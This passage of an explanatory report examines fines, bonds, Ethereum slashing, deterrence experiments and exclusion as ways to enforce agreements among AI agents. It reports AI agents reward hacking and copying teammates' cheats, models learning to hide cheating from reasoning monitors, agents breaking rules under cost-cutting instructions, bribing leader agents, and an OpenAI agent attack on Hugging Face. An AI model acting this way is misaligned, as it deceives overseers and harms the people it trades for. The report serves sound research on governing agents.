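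Lopes Cardoso and Oliveira wanted fines to be high enough to discourage violations but no higher, because unnecessary fines put agents off making contracts. After every step of their simulation, the system counts how many agents violated each obligation. If too many did, it raises the fine for that obligation by 0.1. Otherwise it lowers the fine by 0.01, so it takes ten reductions to undo one increase.

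The paper sets the threshold for "too many" at 10%, but its formula allows a larger share of agents to violate the obligation when few face it. The limit is just under 10% of agents if the whole population faces the obligation at once, and up to 25% if hardly anyone does.

Each simulation had 10,000 agents and lasted 1,000 steps. Fulfilling an obligation cost an agent 10 and gave its partner 12. The agents varied in risk tolerance and in "social awareness", meaning how much they would give up to keep an agreement. Their strategies ranged from comparing the cost of one obligation with the fine for breaking it to searching the whole tree for the best outcome. In the combinations of contract and strategy that Lopes Cardoso and Oliveira report, the fines rose and then settled, with small fluctuations as the system kept trying to lower them.

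Agents that searched the whole tree broke their first obligation because they expected their partners to break the next one. A fallback obligation, such as giving a refund, applies after a violation. Once the fines for violating fallback obligations were high enough, the fines on the main obligations fell to zero. In the computing job, a seller that knows it will have to return the 50 earns nothing by skipping the job and 20 by doing it, so the marketplace needs no separate fine for skipping it.

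This assumes that the system detects every violation, at no cost. If it detected only half, the expected fine would be half as large, and the system would also undercount violations. If 18% of agents broke an obligation, it would record 9% and lower the fine when it should raise it. An adaptive fine therefore needs an independent estimate of how many violations the system misses.

The simulation also shows why high fines drive away cautious agents, including honest ones. An agent signs a contract only if the highest fine it could face in its role is no more than 10 × r / (1 − r), where r is its tolerance for risk on a scale from 0 to 1. An agent with a tolerance of 0.2 accepts fines up to 2.5, and one with 0.5 accepts up to 10. Because Lopes Cardoso and Oliveira spread the tolerances evenly, a third of agents refuse a role with a highest fine of 5, and half refuse one with a highest fine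 of 10.

A cautious agent turns the contract down even if it would always try to keep its agreements, because it might violate an obligation by accident and have to pay the fine. High fines also require large deposits, as Lopes Cardoso and Oliveira note, and some agents cannot afford them.

### Bonds, and agents that cannot afford them

Legal Theory Blog's *Alston on Bonded Penalties for AI Agents* (2026) describes a proposal by Eric Alston, a legal scholar at the University of Wyoming, to make certain AI agents post a bond to get a trading credential. The proposal is mainly for agents whose owners are anonymous, unable to pay or beyond the reach of the courts. The marketplace would hold the money, have first claim on it and take it automatically if a defined event occurred. It would also exclude the agent under the same credential. The bond would cover harm to third parties as well as to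 the agent's trading partners.

Alston argues that a bond affects an agent's choices more directly than the threat of a lawsuit. The agent loses the bond immediately, under a mechanical rule and from resources it controls, whereas a court judgment may arrive years later, depend on how a judge reads the law and fall on somebody else. These are good reasons to prefer a bond when the marketplace can detect breaches, but a bond does not improve detection. If the marketplace catches only one breach in five, an agent with a bond of 100 loses 20 on average by cheating, so a breach that saves it 30 is still profitable.

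Ruan and Zhang (2026), in *AgentCity*, put figures on the size of a bond. AgentCity is a design for an economy of agents with different owners, run through contracts on a blockchain (a shared ledger that no single party controls). An agent that takes on a task deposits a stake, and can lose part of it if it misbehaves. Their condition for deterrence is

detection probability × stake × share of the stake forfeited > profit from misbehaving.

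For a project worth $100,000, the calculated stake is $376,259. This assumes that a dishonest agent could take the project's whole value, that the chance of detection is 80.5%, and that a detected agent forfeits 33% of its stake. The stake is this large mainly because the agent forfeits so little of it. If the agent forfeited all of it, about $124,000 would be enough.

Ruan and Zhang put the cost of locking up $376,259 for 24 hours at about $52, or roughly 5% annual interest. That is cheap for an agent whose owner has the money, but an agent with only $50,000 cannot take the project, however reliable it is. Bonds of this size would leave the most valuable work to agents with wealthy owners.

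The probability of detection also depends heavily on how someone checks the work. Ruan and Zhang estimate the chance of catching a result that is correctly formatted but subtly wrong. The last column applies their estimates to the seller of the computing job.

| Method of checking | Chance of detection | Penalty must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing the file's digital fingerprint | about 0% | no penalty is enough |
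| Having three agents do the same task and vote | 33–67% | 91 to 45 |
| Human review | 70–90% | 43 to 33 |

Voting works only while most voters are honest. Suppose an honest voter spots a bad result half the time. If one of three voters is colluding with the cheat, the chance that at least one of the other two spots the problem is 75%. If two are colluding, they outvote the honest one, and the chance of catching the cheat falls to zero. One extra colluder therefore raises the required penalty from 40 to infinity, so the operator of a marketplace that uses voting has to know whether the voters share an owner.

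*The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (Baxi, 2026) proposes limiting agents by their reliability instead of their capital. Auditors would test how well an agent follows constraints under pressure and assign it to a tier. Each tier would cap the total penalties the agent could owe under all its current contracts, and the certification would weaken over time unless the agent passed another audit. This would let a reliable agent with little money make contracts. However, the cap does not guarantee that an agent can pay what it owes, so buyers would rely on the audits to predict breaches.

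### Ethereum's penalties for validators

The blockchain Ethereum already runs a large system of bonds for automated participants. Its validators are computers that propose and vote on new blocks of transactions. Each one deposits at least 32 ether (ETH), Ethereum's currency, and earns more for this work. A validator that goes offline usually loses about as much as it would have earned. For more serious offences, the network takes part of the deposit and removes the validator, a penalty called slashing.

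The offences all involve contradictory signed messages. According to the official guide *Proof-of-stake rewards and penalties*, a validator commits one if it proposes two different blocks for the same slot, votes for two competing blocks, or casts a vote that conflicts with an earlier one in a way that would rewrite history. The messages prove the offence, and whoever proposes the next block earns a reward for including them. The offence is therefore close to certain to be detected once anybody notices both messages.

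Slashing has two main parts. Under the rules in Ethereum's *Electra* specification, the validator immediately loses 1/4,096 of its balance, which is about 0.008 ETH on a deposit of 32. Eighteen days later it pays a correlation penalty, which depends on how many other validators the network slashed in the 18 days before and after. The formula is

3 × the validator's balance × (total stake of slashed validators / total stake of all validators),

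up to the whole balance.

| Share of all stake slashed in the same period | Correlation penalty on 32 ETH |
|---|---|
| One validator alone | 0.00009 ETH |
| 1% | 0.96 ETH |
| 10% | 9.6 ETH |
| One third or more | 32 ETH |

The figure for a lone validator comes from *Ethereum's Pectra Upgrade*, by Chorus One, a company that runs validators. eth2book.info's *Part 2*, from a technical book by Benjamin Edgington, explains that the correlation penalty grows with the scale of the offence because an isolated offence poses little threat, whereas a mass offence might be an attack. Ethereum treats a block as final once validators with two thirds of the stake have voted for it, so two conflicting blocks can both become final only if at least a third of the stake votes for both. The possible gain from such an attack is enormous, and at that point every attacker loses its entire deposit.

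The first part of the penalty was much larger, at 1/32 of the balance, or 1 ETH, until an upgrade in May 2025 reduced it. The upgrade also let operators merge their validators into larger ones of up to 2,048 ETH. In a design note on the change, mikeneuder called slashing a "credible threat" but worried that unnecessarily high risks would discourage operators from merging. Designers thus lowered the penalty because of the same problem of cautious honest agents.

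The correlation penalty suits deterrence but not individual desert. Suppose two validators make the same mistake in different months. One makes it in a quiet month and pays almost no correlation penalty. The other makes it in a month when the network slashes 10% of all stake, and pays a correlation penalty of 9.6 ETH, although its mistake was no worse. Joining an attack is worse than making a mistake alone, but the formula counts everyone slashed in the same period, whether or not they acted together. A penalty in proportion to the wrong would have to distinguish coordinated attacks from independent mistakes.

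A similar rule could still be useful in a marketplace of software agents, because copies of one model are likely to fail in the same way at the same time. If a faulty update makes 40 of 100 sellers miss their deadlines, buyers cannot simply switch to another seller. A penalty that rises with the number of simultaneous breaches would give owners a reason to use different models. According to Ethereum's guide, the network's own rules have this effect because they make it risky for most validators to run the same software.

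### Breaches that nobody intended

Ethereum's designers created slashing to stop attacks, but it has mostly punished mistakes. As far as Edgington can determine, every slashing but one happened because an operator ran the same validator on two machines, perhaps to keep it online if one failed. The two machines then signed conflicting messages. On 10 September 2025 the network slashed one validator and, about an hour and a half later, a group of 39 more. SSV Labs' *Post-Mortem* (2025) traced the incidents to errors in handling the validators' secret keys, and EthStaker's *Mass Slashing Event 10 Sep 2025* (2025) also attributed them to the operators rather than the software.

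The threat of a penalty can lead people to take precautions against breaches they don't choose. Suppose that one computing job in ten fails after the seller has already spent its 30 on it, and that a backup server costing 5 a job would prevent this. If the marketplace fines sellers 60 for each failed job, a seller without a backup pays an average of 6 a job in fines, so the backup is worth buying. With a fine of 40, the seller would pay an average of only 4 a job and would not buy the backup.

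Penalising accidents makes sense only if somebody could have prevented them at a reasonable cost. If no backup exists, the fine of 60 does nothing but lower the seller's earnings by 6 a job. Edgington made a similar complaint about the immediate penalty for slashing when it was still 1 ETH. He argued that it had only punished small operators for setting up their machines badly, and that Ethereum should abolish it. Ethereum later reduced the penalty, which meets most of his objection because a lone offender now loses very little.

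### Agents with nothing more to lose

Suppose a seller has taken ten orders and posted a single bond of 100 to cover them all. Once it breaks one agreement and loses the bond, it can break the other nine and keep the money without further penalty, saving another 270. The bond therefore protects at most the first order.

Economists call the missing incentive marginal deterrence, meaning that an offender should always stand to lose more by going further. Bentham also held that where a person might commit either of two offences, the punishment for the worse one should be enough to make them prefer the lesser. Taking an entire bond for every breach breaks this rule. Suppose finishing a job costs a seller 30, and the seller loses 100 whether it delivers late or not at all. Once it is late, it saves 30 by giving up. If the fine for lateness is 20 instead, finishing still costs 30 but avoids a further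 loss of 80.

AgentCity grades its penalties. An agent loses 50 units for missing a deadline, 500 for running different code from the code it registered, and its whole stake if its fault causes the project to be abandoned. The drawback is that each smaller penalty must be large enough to deter the offence it punishes, and the total stake must be large enough to leave something to lose for the worst offence.

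The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 is a real example of this problem. As Gans and Holden describe it, most of the tasks the agents discussed among themselves were ones no OpenAI model had solved. The grader gave credit only for a correct answer, and the worst penalty the agents expected was disqualification, which would only deny them that credit. Trying something forbidden was therefore never worse for them than stopping. Agents that believed they were already disqualified had "nothing further to lose".

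One remedy Gans and Holden discuss is to give agents some credit for stopping. A marketplace could do the same by letting a seller that cannot finish a job return the 50 and pay a small charge, such as 5. The seller then has a better option than hiding the problem, and the buyer finds out in time to look for someone else.

### Agents that optimise against the rule

Alston avoids recommending an ideal size for a bond because "any penalty rule becomes a term in the objective" that an agent pursues. Alston expects agents to adapt to the details of a rule faster and more completely than people, who also look for loopholes.

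The rules already described leave room for this. If a marketplace takes a seller's bond when no file arrives by the deadline, the seller can keep the bond by sending a worthless file. In AgentCity, an agent loses 50 units for missing a deadline but 100 if a monitor freezes its task and a human confirms that something was wrong, so an agent that knows its work is bad may lose less by stalling. Under Lopes Cardoso and Oliveira's rule, an owner that controlled the whole population of agents could have 9% of them break their agreements at every step, and the fine would keep falling.

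A marketplace could make its rules less precise, for example by taking the bond of any seller that fails to make "an honest effort" and letting a person decide what that means. A vague rule is harder to exploit, and Alston accepts that human discretion remains necessary in places. But bonds work largely because sellers can easily calculate the expected cost of breaking an agreement, which a vague rule prevents. Vague rules also worry the cautious, honest sellers that the marketplace wants to keep. A reasonable compromise is to use precise rules for what software can check, such as whether a file arrived, and human judgment for whether the file was any good.

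Other agents may tamper with the evidence instead of attacking the rule. Gans and Holden proved that if an agent can erase the evidence of a breach for less than it gains from the breach, no penalty will deter every agent. The marketplace then has to protect its evidence better or make breaches less profitable. For the computing job, escrow would make breaches less profitable if the marketplace can tell a finished job from a fake one.

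## Deterrence: whether penalties change what language-model agents do

A marketplace can calculate how large a penalty would make cheating unprofitable, but the penalty deters only agents that respond to it. Researchers have begun to test whether language-model agents respond to penalties, mostly in experiments from 2026. In these experiments, the threat of a penalty often changes an agent's choice, but the agent's instructions can easily outweigh the threat.

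### Four conditions for deterrence

A penalty deters an agent only under four conditions. The agent must learn that the penalty exists. It must still have that information the next time it could cheat. The possible loss must matter to its choice. And it must then refrain from cheating, even when its instructions favor it.

A person who pays a fine normally remembers it. When a marketplace fines a language-model seller, the model's weights stay the same, so the agent can know about the fine only from text, such as its instructions, its saved notes or the conversation so far. If the next copy of the seller starts without that text, the fine will not affect how it trades. This is mainly a problem for special deterrence, which aims to stop the punished agent from reoffending. For general deterrence, which aims to discourage others, the marketplace can show every seller the rule and a list of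 recent penalties before each deal.

The loss may also not matter to the seller, which has no money of its own. The owner pays the fine, so it affects the seller's choice only if training or instructions lead the seller to protect the owner's money.

A penalty might fail to deter an agent because the agent doesn't remember it, is unaffected by the loss, or has instructions that outweigh it. The penalty might also be too small. An agent that correctly compares gains and losses will still cheat if it expects to gain more than it loses, so an experiment with weak penalties cannot show that agents ignore penalties.

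### Penalising the same agent repeatedly

In *Guardrails Between Agents*, Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026) put ten agents in a simulated town and recorded what the agents did after a sanction. The agents could talk, work and vote, but also punch or intimidate one another, steal, and set fire to buildings. The researchers ran the town 79 times in four studies, for two or three simulated days each, and registered their predictions before each study. Every agent used the same Grok model, because an earlier simulation with Grok agents had been especially violent.

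In the third study, victims and witnesses could report an offence from anywhere in town, and a proven report brought an immediate sanction. One agent, Anchor, committed 233 of the 272 offences and received 54 of the 57 sanctions. The median time between a sanction and the same agent's next offence was one game hour, or a single turn. Offenders also committed 32 offences against agents that had reported them.

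Special deterrence appeared to fail completely with Anchor, but this does not show that a larger penalty would have failed. Anchor had a profile instruction to "manufacture productive conflict", and in its written reasoning it treated a report as more conflict rather than as a loss. By the researchers' rough calculation, an agent gained 80 points of influence from an act of intimidation and lost 210 if a report was proven. Agents reported only about a third of offences, so even if every report was proven, the average loss was about 69 points, less than the gain. The probability of detection would have had to exceed 38% to give an agent that cared only about influence a reason to stop.

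The second study compared penalties against no enforcement and against a system that blocked offences before they took effect. It also compared two kinds of proof. In one version, reports succeeded at about the rate that such offences lead to legal action in New South Wales, from 6.5% for arson to 48.6% for intimidation. In the other, a signed record of every action proved any true report. The table gives totals for five runs of each version.

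| Enforcement | Offences by Anchor | Offences by the other nine agents |
|---|---|---|
| None | 152 | 39 |
| Penalties, uncertain proof | 249 | 18 |
| Penalties, certain proof | 251 | 9 |
| Offences blocked in advance | 0 | 0 |

Nine of the ten agents offended less in the runs with penalties than in those without, and least of all when proof was certain. The tenth, Anchor, whose instructions called for conflict, offended more. This is what one would expect if penalties deterred ordinary agents but not one with such instructions.

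The numbers are small, though, and runs with identical rules varied widely. Agents in this study could file reports only at the police station, and they reported few offences. When the third study removed that restriction, there were fewer offences with certain proof in four of five paired runs, and the other nine agents committed 11 offences instead of 28. However, agents in the runs with certain proof also read in their prompts that "a reported crime is always proven", while agents in the other runs read only that it might be. Reading that statement could have reduced offences even if proof had not been certain.

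Blocking worked better than any penalty. Across the 18 runs in which the researchers' signed-record system enforced a ban on every offence, it refused 341 attempts and let none through. This is regimentation, so the result doesn't show whether the agents had become less willing to offend. Blocking also covers only the actions that somebody thought to list. In one run that allowed a limited amount of intimidation, agents used up the allowance and switched to punching. When one organisation ran the checks and cheated on behalf of its own agents, 71 offences got through.

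The researchers have a stake in these results, since two of them designed the signed record and all three designed the rules that block offences. They published their code and reported every run, including those that stopped early. But they tested only one model and mostly one offender, so the town is better evidence about Anchor than about agents in general.

### Fines from a leader who takes bribes

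A different experiment gives special deterrence more support. Baltaji and Varshney (2026), in *When Transparency Backfires*, had groups of five agents play 4,320 games of 15 rounds, using GPT-5.6 Luna or Claude Haiku 5.5. Each round, every agent received 10 points and chose how many to put into a common fund, which grew and paid out equally to everyone. The group did best if all contributed, but each agent did best by free-riding, which meant keeping its own points and sharing in what the others gave. One agent, the leader, could fine the others. In most games, members could also offer the leader private payments.

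Some groups included a scripted member that contributed nothing and offered the leader one point every round. In these groups, when a GPT-5.6 Luna member offered a payment and escaped a fine, it usually went on paying the leader and contributing nothing. When payments were private, this happened in 58% to 98% of cases, depending on the leader's instructions. When the leader fined a Luna member despite its offer, that member contributed between 0.7 and 5.5 points more in the next round. The increase was about 5 points when everyone could see past payments and fines. Claude Haiku 5.5 members seldom offered payments, but those fined despite offering one also contributed more afterwards.

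These agents had a record of the fine and instructions to maximise their own earnings, and they changed their behaviour after losing money. Part of the increase may have another cause, since a member that has contributed nothing can only contribute nothing again or contribute more. The leaders also chose whom to fine, and every version of the game allowed fines, so the experiment cannot show how much the members would have contributed without them.

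The bribes also weakened the deterrent. In games with private payments and no scripted member, GPT-5.6 Luna leaders told only to maximise their own earnings fined free riders who offered nothing an average of 7.7 points, and those who offered a payment 1.8. For leaders told to put the group first, the averages were 2.3 and 0.7. A member could avoid most of the fine by offering a payment instead of contributing. Allowing payments reduced the group's earnings by 5.5% to 8.4%.

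Claude Haiku 5.5 leaders, by contrast, generally did not go easy on members who paid them, but they often imposed fines so heavy that they reduced the gains from cooperation. In a marketplace, a rule that automatically takes a bond avoids both favoritism and excessive fines when software can verify the breach. When somebody has to judge the quality of a finished job, the seller may have a reason to pay the judge.

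### Threats and the example of others

General deterrence works through what agents expect, so researchers can test it without collecting any fines. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) had twelve models act as a company's purchasing assistant. An environmental regulation covered purchases over $1,000 and favoured certified suppliers. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 and the cheapest supplier overall charged $2,800, so obeying the regulation cost the company an extra $2,400. Some prompts mentioned no fine, while others described fines ranging from $2,400 with an unlikely audit to $7,200 with a likely one.

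When the prompt stated the rule as a command and mentioned no fine, ten of the twelve models always complied. Adding a small, unlikely fine cut Gemini 3 Flash's compliance from 100% to 34%, while a large, likely fine restored it to 100%. When the prompt mentioned the rule without stating it as a command, the small fine lowered compliance in half the models. Kimi K2.5's compliance, for example, fell from 93% to 40%.

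The fine's failure is consistent with deterrence theory. A $2,400 fine that is unlikely to be imposed costs less on average than the $2,400 the company saves by breaking the rule, so an agent that treats the fine as a price should break it. Okamoto and colleagues compare the result with Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini's study of daycare centres, in which more parents collected their children late after the centres introduced a fine. A marketplace that announces a fine of 35 and catches half of all breaches might do worse than one that only tells sellers to keep their agreements.

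*Law in Silico* (2025), which simulates a society with laws and courts, offers further evidence that severity matters. Hyland-Wood and colleagues report that in its simulations of single decisions, agents committed fewer crimes when they expected harsher punishment.

News of an actual penalty can be even more effective. News that another company had paid a fine raised the purchasing agents' compliance under the small fine from 8% to 92% for Grok 4.1 Fast and from 12% to 80% for Gemini 3 Flash. News that another company had escaped an audit had a weaker effect and clearly lowered compliance in only two models. Each combination of conditions had at most 25 usable answers, so any single percentage could be off by about ten points, but the increases for Grok and Gemini are much too large to be noise. The experiment's main limitation is that the agents only made recommendations and were never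 fined.

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, found that agents cheated far more often when they could see that a teammate had cheated successfully. The agents had to solve programming problems in which one test was faulty, so no correct program could pass it. Their instructions forbade them to trick the tests and told them to report any problem they could not solve. GPT-5.6 Luna agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. When they could see that a teammate had cheated and that the automatic check had accepted the work, 94% cheated.

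Rejecting a teammate's cheat did little to stop other agents from cheating. Most agents still copied a cheat labelled "rejected". In another experiment, an AI reviewer turned down 171 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw these cheats also cheated. Vaid also added a line to the record saying an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheat. This cut copying from 96% to 68%, still far above the cheating rate for agents working alone.

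The difference may be partly due to what the agents learned from the example. The purchasing agents already knew how to break the rule, so they learned only about the risk from news of a fine. The programming agents learned of a risk too, but they also saw working code for a test that no honest solution could pass. The line about the audit didn't state the size of the penalty or indicate that the next agent to cheat would receive it. The line also reported both a penalty and a reversed acceptance, so the 28-point drop may be due more to the reversal than to the penalty.

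A marketplace that wants to deter others should therefore publish the penalty but not the method of cheating. If a seller has passed off random numbers as a finished job, other sellers need to know that it lost its bond, but not how it made a file that passed the check. Whether such a notice would work is unknown, because Vaid did not test removing the cheat from the record.

Publicity can also show agents that a penalty is avoidable. In Baltaji and Varshney's games with the scripted free rider, letting everyone see contributions, payments and fines increased the other GPT-5.6 Luna members' offers to the leader by a factor of nine to sixteen. These members could see the free rider contribute nothing and pay one point, often with little consequence.

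Models differ greatly in how they respond to bad examples. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 of Vaid's trials in which it could see a cheat that had been accepted. There was no cheating for a penalty to deter in those trials, so an experiment that used only that model would have found that penalties had no effect.

### Agents that can penalise one another

If no authority is available, agents might enforce agreements themselves. Economists study this with games much like Baltaji and Varshney's, except that all the players can impose penalties. A free rider who contributes nothing to the fund faces the same temptation as the seller of the computing job, but has not broken a promise.

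Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, let seven agents choose between two groups at the start of each of 15 rounds. In one group, members could spend a token to take three tokens from another member or to give another member one. The other group had no penalties or rewards. Each agent could contribute up to 20 tokens.

| Participants | Average contribution | Choices of the group with sanctions | Penalties per reward |
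|---|---|---|---|
| People in an earlier study | 18.3 | 92.9% | 1.66 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0.00 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0% | 0.60 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 70.5% | 0.88 |

People used penalties more often than rewards. Llama-3.3-70B contributed as much as people did but hardly ever penalised anyone, so the penalties it imposed can explain little of its cooperation, though the possibility of a penalty might still have helped. o1-mini, which reasons at length before answering, usually chose the group without sanctions and contributed little. Penalties in a marketplace might likewise fail to deter the sellers who most need deterring if those sellers can trade elsewhere.

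Penalties can also do more harm than good. At its high reasoning setting, o3-mini earned an average of 36.95 tokens a round, less than the 40 it would have earned if nobody had contributed or penalised anyone. All these models are now old. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues also did not run a version without the choice of groups, so their results do not isolate the effect of penalties.

Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, compared games with and without penalties. Four players each had 20 tokens a round, and each token put into a shared fund returned 0.4 tokens to every player. Among people, the option to punish raises contributions in the final round by about 12 tokens. Among agents running six sizes of the open model Qwen 2.5, it lowered them by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens.

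Part of the problem was that in three of the six model sizes, players that contributed more received more penalties, which gives nobody a reason to contribute. The largest model penalised low contributors instead, but its contributions still fell slightly, from 8.0 to 7.5. Calling the penalty a "fee" or a "deduction" made no consistent difference.

A simpler possible explanation is that the agents could not respond to the threat of a penalty because they did not know about it when they made their choice. Teo prints the prompts that the agents received, and the ones asking how much to contribute do not mention penalties. The result is therefore weak evidence that language models ignore penalties, and Qwen 2.5 is too old for the result to show much about current models.

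### Memory, stakes and instructions

Missing information most likely explains Teo's result, but it does not explain Anchor's behavior, because Anchor's reasoning mentioned the reports against it. Having the information is not always enough, either. Teo's agents could read what everybody had contributed in earlier rounds, but their contributions stayed level or rose, whereas people's typically decline.

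Agents in the simulated town also seemed slow to learn from experience. In the runs where one organisation operated the checks dishonestly, it upheld none of the complaints against its own agents. Agents of the other two organisations still filed 3 complaints on the first day and 24 on the second. They may have failed to notice that complaints were useless, but they also had little to lose by complaining. A sensible precaution for a marketplace is to put the penalty and the seller's own record in the text that the seller reads before a deal.

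Agents can respond to penalties even when they have no personal stake. In the purchasing experiment, the company would have paid any fine, yet large fines and news of fines changed the agent's recommendation. Baltaji and Varshney's agents had been told to earn points in a game, and they responded to losing them even though the points had no value outside it. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* also suggests that agents adjust to incentives. Models that the researchers had trained on bad advice and insecure code filed many false reports when they competed for customers. In a fishing game, where overfishing by others reduced their own catch, most of their reports were accurate.

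A penalty can deter an agent only if it interferes with one of the agent's goals. Anchor's goal was conflict, and influence may have mattered little to it. When Hyland-Wood and colleagues switched off the effects of influence in some runs, offences fell in three of six paired comparisons and rose in the other three. Taking influence away was unlikely to prevent the offences if they were not committed to gain it.

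The best-supported finding is that instructions can outweigh a penalty. When Okamoto and colleagues added a board policy that put cost first, compliance in five models fell to between 0% and 4%, whatever the fine. An urgent deadline affected more models, pushing all twelve to 9% compliance or lower with the small fine in place. Adding an instruction to obey the law whatever the user asked fully restored compliance in only one of them, Qwen 3.5 Flash. The agents' reasoning mentioned the rule in 96% of the 6,743 violations that the researchers classified, so the agents had rarely overlooked it.

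This is a reason to aim deterrence at owners. If a seller cheats because its owner told it to cut costs by any means, a fine can lead the owner to change the instruction even if it does not affect the seller's choices. These experiments do not test that, because no owner in them loses money or can rewrite a prompt. The argument fails when the owner cannot be reached or has nothing at risk, as when somebody else paid for the bond.

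### Agents trained by reinforcement learning

The models' weights stayed fixed during all these experiments, whereas reinforcement learning adjusts a model's weights so that actions that earned more reward become more likely. If a developer subtracts 60 from the reward each time a seller is caught keeping the money during training, that behaviour should become rarer. The trained seller does not need to know about the penalties, because they have already changed its weights. This is closer to rehabilitation than to deterrence, although the developer uses the same arithmetic to set the penalty.

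Training can reduce only the breaches that it detects, and a model can also earn more reward by avoiding detection. Vaid cites a 2025 experiment by Baker and colleagues on models that cheated at programming tasks. The researchers used a monitor to check the models' reasoning for signs of cheating, then made its findings part of the training reward. Under strong optimisation, the models kept cheating but stopped revealing their intention in their reasoning. Vaid also reports a 2026 finding by Mitrani Hadida and colleagues that models could learn such concealment even when training penalised only their final actions, and that the concealment carried over to new tasks.

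In terms of the seller's calculation, these models lowered the probability of detection instead of giving up the gain. A marketplace would see fewer proven breaches whether sellers committed fewer or hid them better. To tell the difference, it could rerun some jobs itself and compare the results, instead of relying on the seller's evidence.

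## Incapacitation: suspending, excluding and deleting agents

Penalties did not stop the worst offender in the simulated town, but blocking its actions did. Incapacitation likewise takes away an agent's ability to break agreements, usually after it has broken one.

### How incapacitation differs from regimentation and deterrence

Incapacitation restricts a particular agent because of what it has done or seems likely to do, whereas regimentation restricts every agent before anyone has broken an agreement. A marketplace that requires escrow for every sale is using regimentation. If it requires escrow only for a seller that once kept a buyer's money, it is incapacitating that seller. Nardin and colleagues count only temporary restrictions as incapacitation, but this section also covers permanent bans and deletion because they have the same purpose.

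A suspension can also deter. Cheating once saves the seller 30, but if the marketplace then closes its account, the seller loses 20 for every later job. When detection is certain, this threat should deter any seller that expects at least two more jobs and takes them into account. The suspension itself prevents further cheating even if the seller never knew of the threat.

A marketplace that suspends sellers to incapacitate them needs to suspend only those likely to cheat again, but one that does so to deter others should suspend every seller that cheats, even one that would never do it again.

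### From rate limits to deletion

| Measure | Effect on the seller of computing jobs | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Rate limit | It can take one order a day instead of ten | Raise the limit |
| Narrower permissions | It can take only orders that buyers pay for on delivery | Restore the permission |
| Suspension | It cannot take new orders for 30 days | Wait, or lift it early |
| Revoked credential | It cannot trade at all | Issue a new credential |
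| Exclusion by peers | It can trade only with agents that still accept it | Each agent decides for itself |
| Deletion | Its owner erases its instructions and memory, or the developer erases the model's weights | Impossible, unless somebody kept a copy |

A rate limit caps the payments buyers can lose at 50 a day instead of 500, although the seller can still cheat. Payment on delivery prevents the seller from keeping a buyer's money without delivering, and still lets it earn 20 on each job it finishes. Narrowing a seller's permissions is therefore a better first step than suspending the seller, if the marketplace knows which permission was abused.

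### When excluding a seller pays

A buyer gains 20 if the seller does the job and loses 50 if the seller keeps the money. If b is the chance of a breach, the buyer's average result is

20 × (1 − b) − 50 × b = 20 − 70b.

This is zero when b is 2/7, or about 29%. Buyers are better off without a seller that is more likely than that to cheat.

| Chance of breach | Buyer's average result per job |
|---|---|
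| 5% | +16.5 |
| 10% | +13 |
| 20% | +6 |
| 2 in 7 | 0 |
| 50% | −15 |

The threshold of two in seven applies when the buyer's only alternative is no deal. If another seller with a breach rate of 5% is available, the buyer should prefer it to any seller with a higher rate. A marketplace might also count the seller's honest earnings of 20 from a finished job but leave out any gain from cheating. The average result is then 40 − 90b, and exclusion improves on that only when b is above four in nine, or 44%.

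The marketplace has to estimate b, often from a short record. Suppose 900 of its sellers fail 10% of their jobs and another 100 fail 50%. It excludes every seller that fails at least two of its first five jobs, because two in five is more than two in seven. On average, this removes 81 of the 100 bad sellers but also 73 of the 900 useful ones. Buyers would have been better off keeping nearly half of the excluded sellers. The marketplace will not discover these mistakes by itself, because excluded sellers take no more jobs.

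If the marketplace instead waited until each seller had taken 20 jobs and excluded those that failed six or more, it would remove about 98 of the bad sellers and only 10 of the useful ones. However, each bad seller would meanwhile take 15 more jobs and fail about half of them. Payment on delivery during the trial period would reduce the damage.

### Excluding agents for breaches they have not committed

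Taken literally, the calculation would let a marketplace exclude a seller that has never broken an agreement, perhaps because other agents running on the same model have cheated. The seller, or at least its owner, would suffer for something the seller was only predicted to do. Many people object to imprisoning a person on such a prediction, partly because the person could still choose to behave differently.

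One buyer among many can convincingly argue that refusing to deal with a seller is not a punishment. No buyer owes a seller its business, and avoiding a risky seller condemns nobody. The argument is much less convincing for a marketplace that controls access to all the buyers, because its refusal can cost the seller's owner as much as a heavy fine.

Predictions about software can also rest on better evidence than predictions about people. The marketplace could run the seller's own weights and instructions through a thousand test orders and count the breaches, instead of judging the seller by the record of similar agents. But the seller might recognise the tests and behave better in them, and acting on the results would still penalise its owner for breaches that have not happened.

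A safer policy is to exclude a seller only after a proven breach, and to use predictions only to decide how long the exclusion lasts. *A multiagent network for peer norm enforcement* (Perreau de Pinninck, Sierra and Schorlemmer, 2009) applies a similar condition to a network of sensors, where a device may ignore another device's messages only if the other has already violated the rules. The drawback of waiting for a breach is that every bad seller harms at least one buyer before it is excluded.

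### Exclusion by other agents

In the system that Perreau de Pinninck and colleagues designed, no central authority excludes anyone. An agent that wants to deal with a stranger needs a chain of intermediaries willing to connect them. Other agents can respond to a violator in four ways:

- refuse to deal with it
- give it no contacts
- stop proposing it as a partner to others
- tell the intermediaries what it did

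The intermediaries can check an accusation because they passed along the encrypted messages. They encrypt the text the accuser shows them and see whether the result matches one of those messages.

Perreau de Pinninck and colleagues proved limits on how much harm violators can do. If agents do no more than refuse to deal with those they know to be violators, a violator can cheat each of them once. If every agent responds in all four ways, a violator can cheat only once through each of its direct neighbours. In an example with 100 agents, each with ten neighbours, ten violators could cheat the honest agents up to 900 times if they only refused to deal, but about 90 times if they responded in all four ways.

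These limits assume that every honest agent takes part. Perreau de Pinninck and colleagues therefore also ran 552,960 simulations in which between 10% and 50% of agents enforced the rules. Raising that share from 10% to 50% lowered the violation rate by 18 percentage points. The rate fell by 7.4 points when enforcers stopped proposing violators as partners, and by 3.1 points when they gave violators no contacts.

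Telling the intermediaries lowered the violation rate by only 0.3 points. In simulations with more rounds than agents, it raised the rate by 0.4 points, because violators learned who the enforcers were and avoided them. Enforcers might do better to report violations only to agents they trust.

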